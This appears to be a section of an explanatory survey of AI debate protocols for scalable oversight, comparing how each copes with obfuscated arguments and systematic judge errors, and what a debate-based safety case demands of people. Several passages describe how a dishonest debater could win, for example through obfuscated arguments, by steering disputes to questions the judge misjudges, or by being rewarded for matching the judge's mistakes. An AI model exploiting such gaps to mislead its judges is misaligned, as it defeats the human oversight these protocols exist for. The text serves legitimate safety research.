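*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving posted for the UK's AISI in May 2025, proposes a way to tolerate some of these mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her, with one addition to the usual rules:

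1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will overrule the judge.
2. The set can include at most a fraction ε of all questions, measured against some agreed distribution of questions.
3. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a question in the set, Bob supplies any answer he likes.

Bob can use this power honestly, to correct the judge's mistakes, or dishonestly, to spoil Alice's best evidence. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive mistakes on any fraction ε of the questions.

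In the prime-counting example, there are 25 primes below 100, the judge wrongly thinks that 51 is prime, and Bob may overrule the judge on one number. If Alice claims there are 26, Bob corrects the answer about 51 and wins. But if Alice truthfully claims there are 25, a dishonest Bob can also win, by leaving the mistake alone or by overruling the judge on some other number. Alice therefore has to make a less exact claim, such as that there are between 23 and 27 primes. She wins with this claim because the judge's mistake and Bob's change can together move the count by at most two. She still loses if her range leaves out 25, because Bob can restore the true count.

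Many true claims have no such margin. A commenter on the post gave an extreme case, in which the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Bob can overrule the judge on every relevant question, so Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge. The same could happen with any narrow subject.

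It is also difficult to choose the distribution of questions over which to count the judge's mistakes. If it covers the questions people normally meet, trained debaters might take every dispute to strange questions that together make up less than ε of the distribution. The judge could be wrong about all of them without breaking the assumption, and Bob could overrule the judge on all of them, so even an honest Alice could never win. If the distribution instead covers the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, developers can observe those questions, but they have less reason to expect the judge to be right about them, since the debaters may have chosen them because the judge gets them wrong.

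The first step may also be impractical, because Bob's set could be far too large to write down. The post suggests cross-examination, in which developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. They ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many of the judge's answers. During the debate, Bob can supply his own answer only where Cliff rejects the judge's, and developers reset Cliff after each question so that his choices cannot depend on how the debate is going. But Cliff would have to work out in advance where the whole debate might lead. Choosing which answers to reject as the debate proceeds might be easier, but different branches can depend on the same questions, and the post has no method for dividing Bob's allowance among the branches.

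Nobody can directly measure ε on questions that have no known answers. One suggestion in the discussion under the post was to give teams of experts more time on a sample of questions and see how often the ordinary judge disagreed with them. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped doing useful work and then lower it slightly. The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but people may make more errors than that allows for.

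### Writing out the whole argument

In the original theory, the honest debater has unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to give such a debater a strategy that always works.

The protocol avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. Bob reads it and points to one step, and the human rules on that step. If one of 100 steps is wrong, Bob can check all 100 instead of guessing which branch contains the mistake.

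*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a large change to a software project to illustrate how much work doubly-efficient debate requires of the debaters. In a recursive debate, Bob might say that one function returns the wrong value, then narrow his objection to a library the function uses. Alice might cite the library's documentation, and Bob might reply that it describes a different version. The human then only has to check which version is installed, and Alice never has to explain the rest of the code. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to document how and why every piece works, so that her documentation already answers any objection Bob could raise. The human has equally little to check in both protocols, but in doubly-efficient debate the debaters' work grows with the length of the full argument. That protocol also can't help with questions whose full argument is too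 long to write.

It also doesn't protect against a judge's systematic errors. If an argument has a million possible steps and the judge is wrong about one in 10,000 of them, a false claim would pass at about 100 steps. Alice can look for an argument whose only false step is one of those.

### Estimating the odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back by giving Bob an easier task. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

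The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws an answer to each subclaim at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether those answers would make the original claim true. If Alice correctly predicted the direction in which Bob's estimate was off, she gains and he loses.
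5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new estimate.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the claim, and the human's answer takes the place of the computer's result.

Bob's estimate is *p*, and the result *z* is 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Her reward for the round is *a*(*z* − *p*) times a weight that grows from round to round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

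Take an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. His estimates are consistent, because he also says that exactly one step is wrong. Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. If the human finds the step sound, she gains 0.01, and if the human finds it false, she loses 0.99. On average she gains

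0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob therefore does not lose for failing to find the mistake. Alice can gain only if she knows more about the steps than his probabilities reflect. The main theorem shows that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that prevents such gains on average and needs only somewhat more computing power than hers. In the software example, Bob can say that some parts of the code look risky without finding a bug, and Alice has to supply enough tests to make him raise his estimates.

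The theorem's bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can introduce only a few subclaims at a time.

### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

Bob could also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument, so the guarantee that an honest Alice wins covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance. If two-thirds of published papers support a claim and a simple majority would be enough to establish it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

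The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets correct but unstable arguments lose, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Alice needs only one stable way to make her case, even if there are many unstable ones. She also has to know the right answer to every subclaim she might introduce. Irving explains in a comment on the protocol that without this condition, one could rewrite any problem in a mathematical form that has plenty of independent evidence, none of which Alice could evaluate.

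Even for stable arguments, the average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks exponentially with depth. The theorem guarantees at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth. If ρ is 4, this is 1/256 (about 0.004) at a depth of three and 1/4,096 at a depth of five, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Developers can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked, but at greater depths they would need a great many debates to distinguish that reward from noise.

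The stability condition has also proved hard to state correctly. The main theorem originally contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by redefining how much the subclaims' probabilities may change. The 2025 version also showed how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If nine independent pieces of evidence are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine repeat the same source, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The post's author does not work on debate protocols and had not asked a specialist to check the argument, but the original paper also lists this gap as an open problem.

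It is unclear how often debaters would need this protection. Irving thinks oversight experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more experiments with human participants and for questions designed to provoke such arguments.

### How little the judge can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in February 2026 how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest total number of bits the judge must inspect, in the question's data and the transcript, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. The length of the transcript does not count towards this total, only the bits the judge inspects.

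Their main result is that debates with a small reading cost can settle everything that debates can efficiently settle at all. In symbols,

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)},

where *n* is the number of bits in the question's data. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the addition of a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. The O(log *n*) means that the reading grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the size of the data only about doubles the reading.

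The proof makes the judge's own reasoning part of the debate. In an ordinary debate, the judge would read everything and then carry out a long calculation to reach a verdict. In the proof's version, Alice writes out that calculation, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Most of the bits the judge reads identify that step, and the check itself takes only three bits, one for the step's result and two for its inputs.

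This can't be improved much. If a judge inspects *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, the decision can depend on at most 2*ᵏ* different bits overall. So if the answer could depend on any of a million bits of data, the judge has to inspect at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random does not help in the cases of most interest.

This protocol assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also requires everyone to know the judge's calculation in advance, so that Alice can write it out and Bob can find the wrong step, but nobody can describe a person's judgement that way. A human version would need explicit rules for combining small human verdicts into a large one, and each small verdict would have to be right.

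### Picking a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debaters repeat the process with it. A human judges the last claim they reach.

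Bob picks a subclaim at random, with the choices weighted to make a lie easiest to catch. He finds the weights by solving an optimization problem. If Alice is lying and her argument has stability ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, and at least a 1/ρ*ᵈ* chance of reaching a false leaf at depth *d*.

Suppose the tree has three levels and every claim rests on 99 papers, two-thirds of which support it. The tree then has about 970,000 leaves. With ρ equal to 4, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 293 runs catch it at least 99% of the time. That is far less work than checking the whole tree, but far more human work than the single ruling in doubly-efficient debate. Each extra level multiplies the number of runs needed by about four.

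The protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not just on average. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can beat any dishonest Alice, but the strategy he needs depends on how she plays. Li and colleagues expect this stronger kind of guarantee to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions but assuming nothing about how they answer. The number of questions such a protocol needs grows at least in proportion to ρ*ᵈ*. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgements are related, for example that someone who judges one claim correctly will also judge certain similar claims correctly.

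### An accurate judge is still part of the proof

Three of the protocols deal with arguments that the debaters cannot check, and one deals with judges who make mistakes. Query-efficient debate does neither:

| Protocol | What the human rules on | Rulings | Handles obfuscated arguments | Handles systematic judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling the judge | Any leaf Bob does not overrule | Depends on the debate it is added to | No | Yes, up to a fraction ε |
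| Doubly-efficient debate | One step of a fully written argument | One | Yes | No |
| Prover-estimator debate | The claim at the end of the path | One | Yes, but rejects correct arguments that are unstable | No |
| Query-efficient debate | One step of a calculation | One | No | No |
| Random subclaims | The claim at the end of each path | About ρ*ᵈ* or more | Yes, but rejects correct arguments that are unstable | No |

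In the last four, the theorems define the truth as whatever the human says. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's reward in the last round depends on predicting the human's verdict, so if he knows that people will call 51 prime, he should give that claim a high probability even though it is false. The protocol then rewards both debaters for agreeing with the mistake.

Asking for many rulings can make an honest debater more likely to lose. Suppose the human wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves and Alice's argument is correct. Over 293 runs, the chance that the human rejects at least one of her leaves is 1 − 0.99²⁹³, or about 95%. If one rejected leaf is enough to convict her of lying, she will nearly always lose. Having several people rule on each disputed leaf would remove most random mistakes but not the ones they share.

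Stability does not solve this problem. A stable conclusion remains true even if a few of its subclaims are false. But these protocols check only a few subclaims and treat a false one as proof that Alice has lied, so a single misjudged leaf can still decide the debate. Combining a stable argument with Bob's power to overrule the judge might help, but none of these protocols does so. Irving's 2025 post raised the possibility of using that power in recursive debate.

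Besides judging the leaves, people in Li and colleagues' protocol must be able to confirm that correct answers to all the subclaims would settle the claim above them. Ought's judges often missed cases where the subclaims did not settle the claim. Li and colleagues make this check easier by allowing splits to be rejected if they are hard to verify, which again excludes some correct arguments.

### What the safety case asks of people

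A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI system that is somewhat better than people at alignment research and works only inside the company that built it. The argument holds only if training has made the system good at debate, doing well at debate means being mostly honest, the system stays honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate some mistakes.

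Human judgement matters most for the second of these. According to the sketch, debate would reward the right behaviour if developers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Without that guarantee, a model might avoid trying certain arguments in training, so training could never reward or penalize them. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol are partial solutions to obfuscated arguments. Neither provides good human input, so developers would still need it even with better theory about obfuscation.

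The sketch covers only low-stakes work, where no single mistake is disastrous and developers can keep training the system as they find errors, so judges can sometimes be wrong. This helps if mistakes are rare and scattered. If the system gives 1,000 answers a day and 1% are wrong for unrelated reasons, researchers may notice and correct most of the ten mistakes. But those ten could all concern the same question, such as whether a certain kind of safety test is reliable. Later work would then build on the same false answer, and more training with the same judges would reinforce it. A low average error rate is therefore not enough for the safety case unless developers also have some reason to think the errors are not concentrated in this way.

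### Whether people can carry this much weight

Researchers disagree about whether human institutions can meet such conditions. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate from August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people. Irving, who had by then left AISI to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization, indicated that he strongly disagreed. They then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

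Irving does not take success for granted. In a June interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Reed, 2026), he said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Judges' accuracy with today's systems might therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy after that shift, when debaters may be much better at finding their mistakes.

Yudkowsky's doubt about institutions applies to more than their ability to judge a leaf. Even if a protocol leaves the judge with one simple ruling, people still have to decide how large ε should be, which ways of splitting a claim are valid, whether pieces of evidence are independent, and when the stakes are low enough to tolerate mistakes. They would have to do this without a debate protocol they had already shown to be reliable.
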